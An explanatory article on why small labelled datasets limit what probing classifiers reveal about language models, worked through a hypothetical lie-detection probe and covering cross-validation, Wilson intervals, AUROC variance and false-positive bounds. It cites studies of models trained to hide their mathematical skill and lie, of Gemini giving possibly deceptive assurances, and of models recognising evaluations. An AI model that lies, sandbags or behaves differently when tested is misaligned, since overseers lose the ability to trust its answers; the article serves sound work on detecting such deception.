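# How small labelled datasets limit what classifier experiments show about language models

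## What a classifier experiment is and what it is used to claim

A language model computes its next word in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes in the activations and outputs a label such as "lie" or "honest". If the probe labels new text correctly, that is some evidence that the activations hold the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method's original use, predicting linguistic properties from a model's internal representations. Safety researchers now use probes to try to detect lying and harmful requests, and to distinguish tests from real use.

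Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common datasets for this work range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Some work on lying uses even fewer examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hide their skill at mathematics, using 50 questions meant to draw out the lie and 50 control questions.

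### From prompts to a conclusion

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether a language model internally represents the fact that it is lying. The team writes factual questions and, before each one, uses a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) to tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The team then runs the model and saves the replies.

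Somebody then has to label the transcripts. A false answer may not be a lie, because the model may not know the correct one. To address this in a set of prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues also asked each question under a neutral prompt and kept only the questions that the model then answered correctly. The invented team does the same and ends up with 200 transcripts, of which 100 are lies and 100 are honest replies. A transcript together with its label is a labelled example, and n, the number of labelled examples, is 200.

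Next the team turns each transcript into numbers. It picks a layer and reads the activations at the last token of the reply. Each activation is a feature, and the number of features per transcript, d, is 4,096.

Features can also come from the text alone. *RogueAI* (2026), a study of a game in which a player questions truthful and deceptive AI agents, compares 2,269 labelled answers by length, hedging words and questions put back to the player. The deceptive agent averaged 0.36 question marks per answer and the truthful one 0.12. A classifier that uses three such counts as features needs no access to the model's internals, and a good score from it supports a claim about how the model writes when it lies. Activations also carry the length and tone of a reply, so a probe trained on them may score well because of the same surface cues, even though its score seems to be stronger evidence about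 the model's internals.

To fit its classifier the team uses logistic regression, which is also the baseline probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes. Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d))

Fitting means finding the weights that make the known labels of the training examples as probable as possible.

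The classifier in the invented study has 4,096 weights, fitted to at most 200 examples. With that many weights, it can reproduce the training labels perfectly even by relying on accidental patterns, such as the lies being about rivers more often than the honest replies were. This is called overfitting, and because of it a high score on the training examples is almost no evidence that the classifier can tell new lies from honest replies.

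The standard protection is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. The team fits the weights on the training set, uses the validation set for choices such as which layer to read, and uses the held-out test set only to compute the final score. This division is a problem when labels are few, because each example put in one set is unavailable to the others. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect. For their main results, they used no validation set and fixed the settings in advance, reasoning that anyone with so few positive examples could not spare one for validation.

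The invented team then uses cross-validation. It divides the 200 transcripts into five parts of 40, trains a probe on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every transcript has been classified by a probe that wasn't trained on it. The probes classify 140 of the 200 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 70%, and the team writes that the model represents lying.

Chance here is 50%, because the two classes are equal in size. Accuracy is misleading when the classes are unequal. If only 2% of transcripts are lies, a classifier that labels every transcript honest scores 98%. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an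 honest reply, and the lie scores higher in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the team counts every score above 0.5 as a lie, it classifies four of the six replies correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Moving that threshold can change the accuracy but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why labels are scarce

Labelled datasets are often small partly because of their cost. Somebody has to read each transcript or check the labels a program produced, and Zhu and colleagues describe larger probing datasets as "expensive to collect".

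A shortage of examples is harder to fix when the behaviour itself is rare. A developer who monitors a mostly well-behaved model will have thousands of harmless replies and perhaps three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that the harmless replies help in this situation. On an honesty benchmark with one to ten positive examples, training their five best probes on all 340 available negatives, instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised AUROC by 0.055 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain shrank to 0.007. In their spam-detection task, they also had a language model write extra positives. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples, but performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, possibly because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

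With deception, it may also be impossible to say what the right label is, even with more annotators. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss several cases from Google DeepMind. In one, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility after a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The benchmark's rules count this as dishonest, but it could equally be fiction written on request. In another case, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was so hard to talk out of the role that they thought the prompt had changed what it believed, in which case "I am Qwen" is not a lie. They also thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 did not deceive strategically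 at all in natural settings.

Cooney and colleagues study a narrower target, false statements that the model believes to be false. They trained models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief, and discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. This makes the labels more reliable, but they acknowledge that the remaining lies are the easiest to detect from the reasoning.

### Five kinds of claim

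The hypothetical study produced a single number, 70%. Researchers use numbers like it to support quite different claims, and each claim needs its own kind of data.

| Claim | Example | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The probe is right 70% of the time. | Enough held-out transcripts of the kind the sentence is about |
| Comparison | Layer 20 beats layer 10. | Scores for both layers on the same transcripts, and enough of them to show the gap |
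| Absence | The model does not encode lying. | Evidence that the procedure would find a signal if there were one |
| Transfer | The probe detects lying in general. | Kinds of lie that played no part in training |
| Rate | The model lies in 2% of replies. | A random sample of ordinary replies, with no balancing of the classes |

One abstract can contain several of these claims. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that deception probes reach 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion parameters (a level), that accuracy peaks in the middle layers (a comparison), and that probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models do no better than chance. A reader might infer from the last result that small models do not represent deception, which would be an absence claim.

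It is risky to conclude from a failed probe that a model does not encode a property. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models recognise that they are being tested. They built probes for six models and tested how well the probes separated real user chats from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, the probe performed at around chance in all but the earliest layers when the researchers used activations from only the last token of the prompt. When they averaged activations over all the tokens, the probe could separate the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers. A failed probe therefore rules out only one way of reading the activations with one set of training examples.

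The size of the training set can decide the winner of even a clean comparison, as a case below illustrates, although comparisons look safer because both sides share the same data. Zhu and colleagues call a comparison clean if the two configurations share the task and differ in either the source of the features or the classifier, but not both. "Layer 20 beats layer 10" qualifies if the team used the same transcripts and the same kind of probe for both layers.

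Transfer claims matter most for safety, because the lies a developer fears are not the lies in the dataset. Cooney and colleagues took a type of probe that separates prompted lies from honest replies well and tested it on lies they had trained into models. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. So the probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, but a threshold set on ordinary chat replies separated them barely better than chance. Whether the probe "transfers" therefore depends partly on which metric the claim uses. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also report a fall in AUROC, from 0.99 on the trained type of lie to 0.67 on new types.

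The invented study cannot support any claim about rates, because the team arranged for half of its transcripts to be lies. Heidari and colleagues, by contrast, measured how often models showed signs of thinking they were being evaluated. They had another language model grade 3,000 replies from each of their six models, and in every model at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign. For Nemotron3-49B, only 0.17% of replies, or about five, showed any sign. These figures apply to MASK prompts and to a grader told to choose the lower category when in doubt. They don't show how often the same models would voice this suspicion in ordinary use.

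### Three ways to have too little data

A "small" dataset may have too few examples to train the classifier, too few to test it, or too few kinds of example.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows how much worse probes perform when they are fitted on too few labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and scored them on 36,000 held-out examples, enough to make the scores reliable. With few labels, their all-layer probes for true and false statements scored near chance. A probe needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to the best error it could reach on the largest model they fitted, which has 72 billion parameters, and 8,200 on the smallest, which has half a billion. The invented team fits each probe on 160 transcripts. With that many labels, the fitted curves give an AUROC of roughly 0.68 for the large model and 0.51 for the small one,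 although the same probes would reach about 0.94 and 0.82 with unlimited labels. A team that tried the small model with 160 labels would probably report that it had found nothing.

These thresholds are specific to one demanding task, in which a true and a false statement differ only in the answer ("United States Army" against "United States Marine Corps"), and to a probe that reads every layer. Wu and Wei found that a simpler probe on the last token came close to its best performance with fewer labels. Heidari and colleagues derived their probes' directions from just 16 pairs of prompts, and the probes still exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at the best layer of each model.

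A classifier experiment can have too few training examples, too few test examples, or both. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies models that generate body movement rather than language, but the same statistics apply. It compares a predictor that uses one feature with a probe that uses 512. The one-feature predictor performs about the same however much training data it gets, and the probe overtakes it somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. A researcher who stopped at 50 would have concluded that the one-feature predictor was better, however large the test set. The project's pilot also had only 12 test prompts, too few to tell which was better. Adding test prompts would have fixed that problem but not the shortage of training prompts.

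A dataset can contain too few kinds of example, and a larger n can hide this. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote prompts typical of real use in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and a standard evaluation-awareness probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Format and context had always gone together in the probe's training data, so more examples from the same sources could not have separated them. With a probe trained on pairs that broke this link, the error on the rewritten prompts dropped to 7.2%. Wu and Wei report a related flaw that is common in publicly available safety datasets, where the words alone often give the label away and probes reach near-perfect scores with very few labels.

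Even with a million transcripts from the same two system prompts, the invented team would still not know whether the probe responds to lying or to the instruction to lie. The extra transcripts would give it a very narrow confidence interval (the margin of error around a score) for the probe's accuracy on those prompts. With only 200 labels, the team also has to decide which shortage to address first, because a transcript used to score the probe can't be used to fit it, and one that repeats a familiar kind of lie takes the place of one with a new kind.

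## How precisely a small test set measures a score

In the invented study, the first of the five probes trains on 160 transcripts and classifies 28 of the other 40 (70%) correctly. Suppose the team stops there and keeps this probe unchanged. Its true accuracy, p, is the share of all transcripts of this kind that it would classify correctly. The team has to estimate p from 40 transcripts, and a different 40 would have given a somewhat different score.

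### The standard error of an accuracy

Each test transcript gets a 1 if the probe is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The average of these numbers over all possible transcripts is p. A correct answer has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average, while a wrong answer has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance (the average squared distance from the average) is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

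If the transcripts are independent, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 40, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points. About 95% of test sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the team can expect an error of up to 14 points in either direction.

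The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *Cross-validation*, a tutorial on machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux's website, computes the range that contains 95% of the measured accuracies for a classifier that is right 70% of the time. The range is 18 points wide with 100 test examples, 5.7 points with 1,000 and 1.8 points with 10,000. Scores varied even more in the tutorial's own experiment because each new split also meant fitting a new classifier.

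### Turning the error into an interval

The formula depends on p, which the team is trying to estimate. The textbook solution, the Wald interval, substitutes the measured accuracy for p and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For 28 correct out of 40, that gives 56% to 84%.

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, where the standard error is the one that this value of p would produce. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation. With p̂ for the measured accuracy and z = 1.96, the solution is:

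[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 28 of 40, this gives an interval of 55% to 82%. The midpoint is 68%, slightly below the measured 70%, because the formula in effect adds about four extra transcripts, half of them right and half wrong. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds them explicitly. It adds two successes and two failures, giving 30 of 44, and then applies the Wald formula to get 54% to 82%.

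The exact interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end, 53%, is the accuracy at which a probe would get 28 or more of 40 right only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 83%, is the accuracy at which it would get 28 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. This method contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies whatever p is, but that guarantee makes the interval slightly wider.

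A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after k correct answers out of n the accuracy p has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 28 correct out of 40, the distribution is Beta(29, 13) and the interval is 54% to 82%. This interval is more natural to interpret than a confidence interval because, given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that p lies inside it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the method to graded answers and proposes collecting more results until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance.

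With 40 transcripts, the probe could be barely better than guessing or right four times out of five, whichever method the team picks. Pooling the five folds gives 140 correct predictions out of 200 and a Wilson interval of 63% to 76%. That interval would be correct if the predictions were independent, but they aren't quite, because the five probes share most of their training data and transcripts written from the same question tend to succeed or fail together. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for related examples were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

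The table shows what different test sets can establish when the examples are independent. (Nobody can get exactly 70% of 25 examples right, but the formulas accept the number anyway.)

| Test examples | Standard error at 70% accuracy | 95% Wilson interval if 70% are right | Lower end of the interval if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 50% to 84% | 87% |
| 40 | 7.2 points | 55% to 82% | 91% |
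| 100 | 4.6 points | 60% to 78% | 96% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 63% to 76% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67% to 73% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 69.1% to 70.9% | 99.96% |

The Wald interval fails in the last column. A perfect score makes p̂(1 − p̂) zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text written by language models, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 trials, for which the Wald interval is 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, ran 30 trials per condition, and several behaviours appeared in all 30 or in none. The Wilson intervals for those results are 88.6% to 100% and 0% to 11.4%. The study used only one scenario, so these intervals apply to further trials of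 that scenario and not to other scenarios.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends the simple method for evaluations in general, which is to report the standard error and use the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. The justification is the central limit theorem (CLT). The average of n independent results follows a bell curve more closely as n grows, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

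Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on intervals based on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred examples. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, these intervals extended above 100% for some models and had zero width for others. To look for less visible failures, they ran simulations in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%.

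With 100 questions, the CLT intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. Coverage was worse on smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which resamples the test examples thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores, also had coverage below 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% coverage even on small datasets, while the exact interval tended to be too wide. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single accuracy.

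The main simulation slightly favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals could be too wide on small datasets, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the CLT intervals.

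Averaging over all accuracies also makes the CLT look better than it is for a good classifier. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, held the true value fixed instead. For a classifier with a true recall (share of positives caught) of 95% and only 10 positives to test it on, the Wald interval's coverage was 40%. Such a classifier catches all 10 with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the interval is then the single point 100%, which excludes the true value. The bootstrap did no better, at 38%, because resampling ten correct answers can only produce ten correct answers. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 examples and a true value of 95%. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%, but considers the Wilson and exact intervals reasonable too.

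Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT is fine whenever its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a given n is large enough, and that the better intervals are just as easy to use and do no worse on large datasets.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to Bowyer and colleagues, and its results mostly support them. Arawjo simulated tests with true pass rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from large real benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. For a single pass rate on 10 to 100 examples, the Wilson interval and the related Bayesian Jeffreys interval performed best, and Arawjo recommends Wilson. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about comparing two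 models on the same questions, where an older formula performed better in the worst cases than their Bayesian method.

The choice between Wald and Wilson intervals barely matters for the invented study. Wald gives 56% to 84% and Wilson gives 55% to 82%, a difference unlikely to change any decision about the probe. The choice does matter for scores near 0% or 100% on a few dozen examples. Lie detectors with very few false alarms produce such scores, so a developer who wants to deploy one has more reason to care about the choice than the invented team does.

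### Which examples count

The n in these formulas is the number of examples used to compute the score, which may be much smaller than the test set. For recall, n is the number of positives, and for precision, the share of flagged examples that really are positive, it is the number of flagged examples. If the invented team's 40 test transcripts include 20 lies and the probe detects 14 of them, its recall is also 70%, but the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%.

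Anglin calculates in advance how many examples a test set needs. Measuring a proportion near 70% to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes 78 examples. Measuring it to within 5 points takes 320, and to within 2.5 points takes 1,288. Measuring a recall near 90% to within 5 points takes fewer, 145 positive examples. But if lies make up 2% of replies, finding 145 lies means labelling about 7,250 replies.

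The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, needs separate treatment because it isn't a simple proportion. Researchers often use bootstrapping to estimate its confidence interval. In Anglin's simulations with 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them positive, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one artificial example of each outcome (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in nearly every case.

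### AUROC

A probe that has learned nothing will rarely score an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a particular test set. How far it strays follows from a counting argument. Rank all the test examples by score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If the scores carry no information, the ranks of the positives are a random draw from these N numbers. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, and no ties, the sum of the positives' ranks has variance n₊n₋(N + 1)/12. AUROC is this sum minus a constant, divided by the number of pairs, n₊n₋. Dividing the variance by the square of the number of pairs gives:

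variance at chance = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

For the invented study's 100 lies and 100 honest replies, the variance is 201/120,000, so the standard deviation is about 0.04. A useless probe would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. On a single fold with 20 lies and 20 honest replies, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the range widens to 0.32–0.68. An AUROC of 0.65 on such a fold could easily be luck.

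This formula applies only to a probe with no information, so it can show whether a score is surprising but can't provide the margin of error around a good one. For that, write A for the true AUROC. The variance becomes:

[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ n₋)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. These terms appear because the pairs share examples. Each lie appears in 100 pairs, and if its score is unusually low, it scores below the negative in most of them. The 10,000 pairs therefore carry far less information than 10,000 independent examples would.

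When Q₁ and Q₂ are unknown, Hanley and McNeil's 1982 approximation sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At A = 0.5 both equal 1/3, and the long formula reduces to the short one.

Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an accuracy of 70%. The AUROC is then about 0.77. With 100 examples of each kind, the approximation gives a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.84. At an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error drops to 0.016. If every lie in a small test set outscores every honest reply, the measured AUROC is 1, and the formula again gives a standard error of zero. Every bootstrap resample also gives an AUROC of 1.

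Now suppose the team has 1,000 honest replies and only 10 lies. This test set is five times the size of the balanced one, but at an AUROC of 0.77 its standard error is 0.088, more than two and a half times that of the balanced set. This is because AUROC is an average over the lies. Each lie has a percentile, the share of honest replies that it outscores, and the mean of these percentiles is the AUROC. Adding honest replies makes each percentile more precise, but there are still only 10 to average. The standard error therefore stays above √((Q₂ − A²)/n₊), which also rounds to 0.088 here, and only adding lies can lower that limit. When positives are rare, readers of an AUROC should first check how many there are, because the total size of the test set reveals little about its precision.

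### Low false-positive rates

A monitor that reads a million honest replies a day and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore want false-positive rates well below 1%, which are very hard to demonstrate with a small test set.

Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on n honest replies. If its true false-positive rate is f, the probability of this clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest plausible f, called the 95% upper bound, is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to any event that occurs zero times in n trials.

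If a classifier raises no false alarms on 100 honest replies, its false-positive rate could still be up to 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest replies with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm among n honest replies, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing the same thing takes about 4,700 replies.

Two-sided intervals give a slightly higher upper bound than the rule of three. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, reports an upper limit of 5.6% for zero failures in 65 trials, where the rule of three gives 4.6%. The main reason is that a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

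A test on 3,000 honest replies will often fail to show that a probe meets the target, even when it does. If the probe's true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the target, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 3,000 replies and has only a 22% chance of raising none. To show reliably that a probe meets the target, a team needs either a much better probe or a much larger test set.

Many papers fix the false-positive rate and report how many positives the classifier catches at that rate, for example "40% of lies detected at a 1% false-positive rate". To compute this from 100 honest replies, researchers sort the replies by score and set the threshold at the second-highest score, so that exactly one reply, or 1%, scores above it. The threshold therefore depends entirely on what the top two honest replies in the test set happened to score.

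The true false-positive rate at that threshold follows a Beta(2, 99) distribution, with an average of 2%, twice the stated rate, and a 95% range from 0.24% to 5.4%. The detection rate rises and falls with it. With the two bell curves from the AUROC example, a probe catches about 10% of lies at a true false-positive rate of 1%. The same probe could appear nearly useless or moderately useful depending on two honest replies, because it catches 4% of lies if the threshold really flags 0.24% of honest replies and 29% if it flags 5.4%.

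An ordinary confidence interval around the detection rate treats the threshold as fixed. If the probe caught 40 of 100 lies, the Wilson interval would be 31% to 50%, but that range reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test lies. Adding lies would narrow the interval without making the threshold more reliable. With 20 honest replies in a single fold, the team can't set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, because one false alarm is already 5%. With 3,000 honest replies, the same procedure leaves 30 above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate would usually lie between 0.7% and 1.4%.

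## Why scores change between splits and seeds

The invented team's 70% came from one random division of its 200 transcripts into five folds. Suppose a colleague reruns the code with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The new seed puts the transcripts in different folds, so each probe trains on a different set of 160, and the probes classify 134 of the 200 correctly. A third seed gives 145. The team now has scores of 70%, 67% and 72.5% from the same data. The gaps between these scores show only part of the margin of error, and often the smaller part.

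### What a rerun changes

The score depends on which transcripts the team collected, which fold each one is assigned to, and any randomness in fitting the probe. A new seed redraws the folds and repeats the fitting, but the 200 transcripts stay the same.

For some probes, the seed affects the score only by changing the split. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so training it until it converges gives the same weights from any starting point. A small neural network, or a logistic regression stopped after a fixed number of steps, can end up with different weights with different seeds, even on the same split.

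The variance of a score is the variance between samples of transcripts plus the average variance between reruns on one sample. Averaging R independent reruns divides the second part by R but doesn't change the first. Suppose the standard deviation is 3.5 points between samples and 2 points between reruns. A single run then has a standard error of √(3.5² + 2²), or 4.0 points, and the average of 100 reruns on one sample has a standard error of 3.5. But a team that estimated the standard error from those 100 scores alone would divide their standard deviation of 2 points by √100 and report 0.2.

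### Three ways to rotate the test set

In k-fold cross-validation, each example is in the test set exactly once. The invented team used five folds, so any two of its training sets share 120 of their 160 transcripts.

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are examples. The team would fit 200 probes, each on 199 transcripts, and test each on the one left out. Only one such split exists, so a new seed can't change it. On balanced data, however, this method can push accuracy below chance. When a lie is left out, the training set has 99 lies and 100 honest replies. A probe that found no signal and always chose the more common label would therefore label every left-out lie honest and every left-out honest reply a lie. Its accuracy would be 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing.

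With repeated random splitting, the team picks 40 transcripts at random for testing, trains on the other 160, and repeats this with new draws as often as it likes. After 100 splits, each transcript has been in the test set about 20 times, and two test sets share eight transcripts on average. The average score hardly depends on any one split, but all 100 scores come from the same 200 transcripts.

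### The accuracy of this probe or of the procedure

Bengio and Grandvalet's *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* distinguishes the error of one trained classifier on new examples from the average error of a training procedure over many training sets of the same size. A developer who wants to install a particular probe as a monitor needs to know that probe's own error. A researcher who says that layer 20 carries more information about lying than layer 10 needs something closer to the average, because the claim shouldn't depend on which transcripts the probes were trained on.

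A held-out test set measures the accuracy of one probe, and the binomial intervals above apply to that accuracy. They are too narrow for the accuracy of the training procedure, because all 40 test results come from the same probe and an unlucky training set tends to make them all worse together. Bengio and Grandvalet showed this with linear regression on 30 features. Even with ten independent training sets and ten independent test sets, the formula that treats every test error as independent greatly underestimated the variance, including at large sample sizes.

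Cross-validation averages the accuracy of several probes. The result is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average accuracy at the training-set size used, so the invented team's 70% describes probes trained on 160 transcripts. Many teams then train a final probe on all their data and release it without testing it on unseen data. If the 40 extra transcripts help, the final probe's accuracy will probably be a little above 70%. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes this gap very small because each of its probes trains on 199 of the 200 transcripts.

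### Why fold scores depend on each other

The invented team's five fold scores are not independent, because each transcript that tests one probe also helps to train the other four. One badly mislabelled transcript, for instance, can damage four probes at once. The team therefore can't get a correct margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √5, since that formula assumes the scores are independent.

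Bengio and Grandvalet write the variance of the cross-validated score in terms of three quantities. With n examples in folds of m, it is:

variance = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when the accuracy p is 70%. ω is the covariance between the results on two examples in the same fold, which arises because the same probe produced both. γ is the covariance between the results on two examples in different folds.

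For the invented study, the formula becomes 0.005σ² + 0.195ω + 0.8γ. The first term alone gives the binomial standard error, 3.2 points. The covariances ω and γ have much larger weights, so even tiny covariances matter. If both are 0.001, the correlation between the results on any two transcripts is about 0.005, yet the standard error rises to 4.5 points. No one could detect such a small correlation by looking at the predictions. The covariance between folds can also be negative, and then the binomial formula may overstate the error.

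The title of Bengio and Grandvalet's paper states their main result. No formula applied to the results of one k-fold cross-validation gives, on average, the correct variance for every possible data distribution and learning method. The proof first shows that such a formula could use only squares and products of the individual errors. These come in three kinds, and if μ is the average error, their expected values are:

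- σ² + μ² for the square of one error,
- ω + μ² for the product of two errors in the same fold,
- γ + μ² for the product of two errors in different folds.

A formula can combine the three averages with weights a, b and c. To match the true variance, it needs a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the unwanted μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no choice of weights meets both conditions.

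The team has only one cross-validated score, so it can't tell how much the score would vary in other samples. Repeating five-fold cross-validation with new splits doesn't help, because the new scores come from the same transcripts. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem. In two-fold cross-validation, the two training sets share no examples, but the folds are still dependent because each half is used to train one probe and test the other.

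The theorem still allows formulas that are nearly right in many situations, or right under extra assumptions. How much the theorem matters depends on how stable the classifier is. In simulations with ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds contributed a lot to the total variance in small samples and very little in large ones, where every training set produced nearly the same model. When they added outliers to the data, that covariance contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per parameter. These were regression problems, so the proportions may differ for probes. Changing the number of folds changed the variance only gradually, and the theory gave no reason to prefer either extreme, two folds or leave-one-out.

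*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) says that formal guarantees for variance estimates of this kind are quite complex to derive, and compares the many proposed methods by experiment instead.

### How large the errors are

Simulations can measure the true error of cross-validation because researchers can generate as much new data as they need. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, drew examples from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, spaced so that a linear classifier would be right about 75% of the time. Each trial used a small sample for cross-validation, then tested the classifier on 10,000 fresh points. The difference between the two accuracies is the error of cross-validation. Varoquaux repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, using both leave-one-out and 50 random splits with 20% of the data held out.

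The table gives the observed errors in percentage points, next to two ways of predicting them. The binomial column uses the standard error formula from the previous section with a true accuracy of 75%. The "naive" columns divide the spread of the scores across folds or splits by the square root of the number of scores. All the ranges cover the middle 90% of cases, so they are narrower than the 95% intervals used elsewhere.

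| Examples | Binomial | Leave-one-out, observed | Leave-one-out, naive | 50 splits, observed | 50 splits, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.0 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±7.1 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

With 100 examples, a leave-one-out score of 75% could easily belong to a classifier whose true accuracy is 65% or 85%. In this simulation, repeated splitting had smaller errors than leave-one-out at every size, and from 300 examples on, its errors were about as large as the binomial formula predicts. The formula underestimated the errors of leave-one-out at every size in the table.

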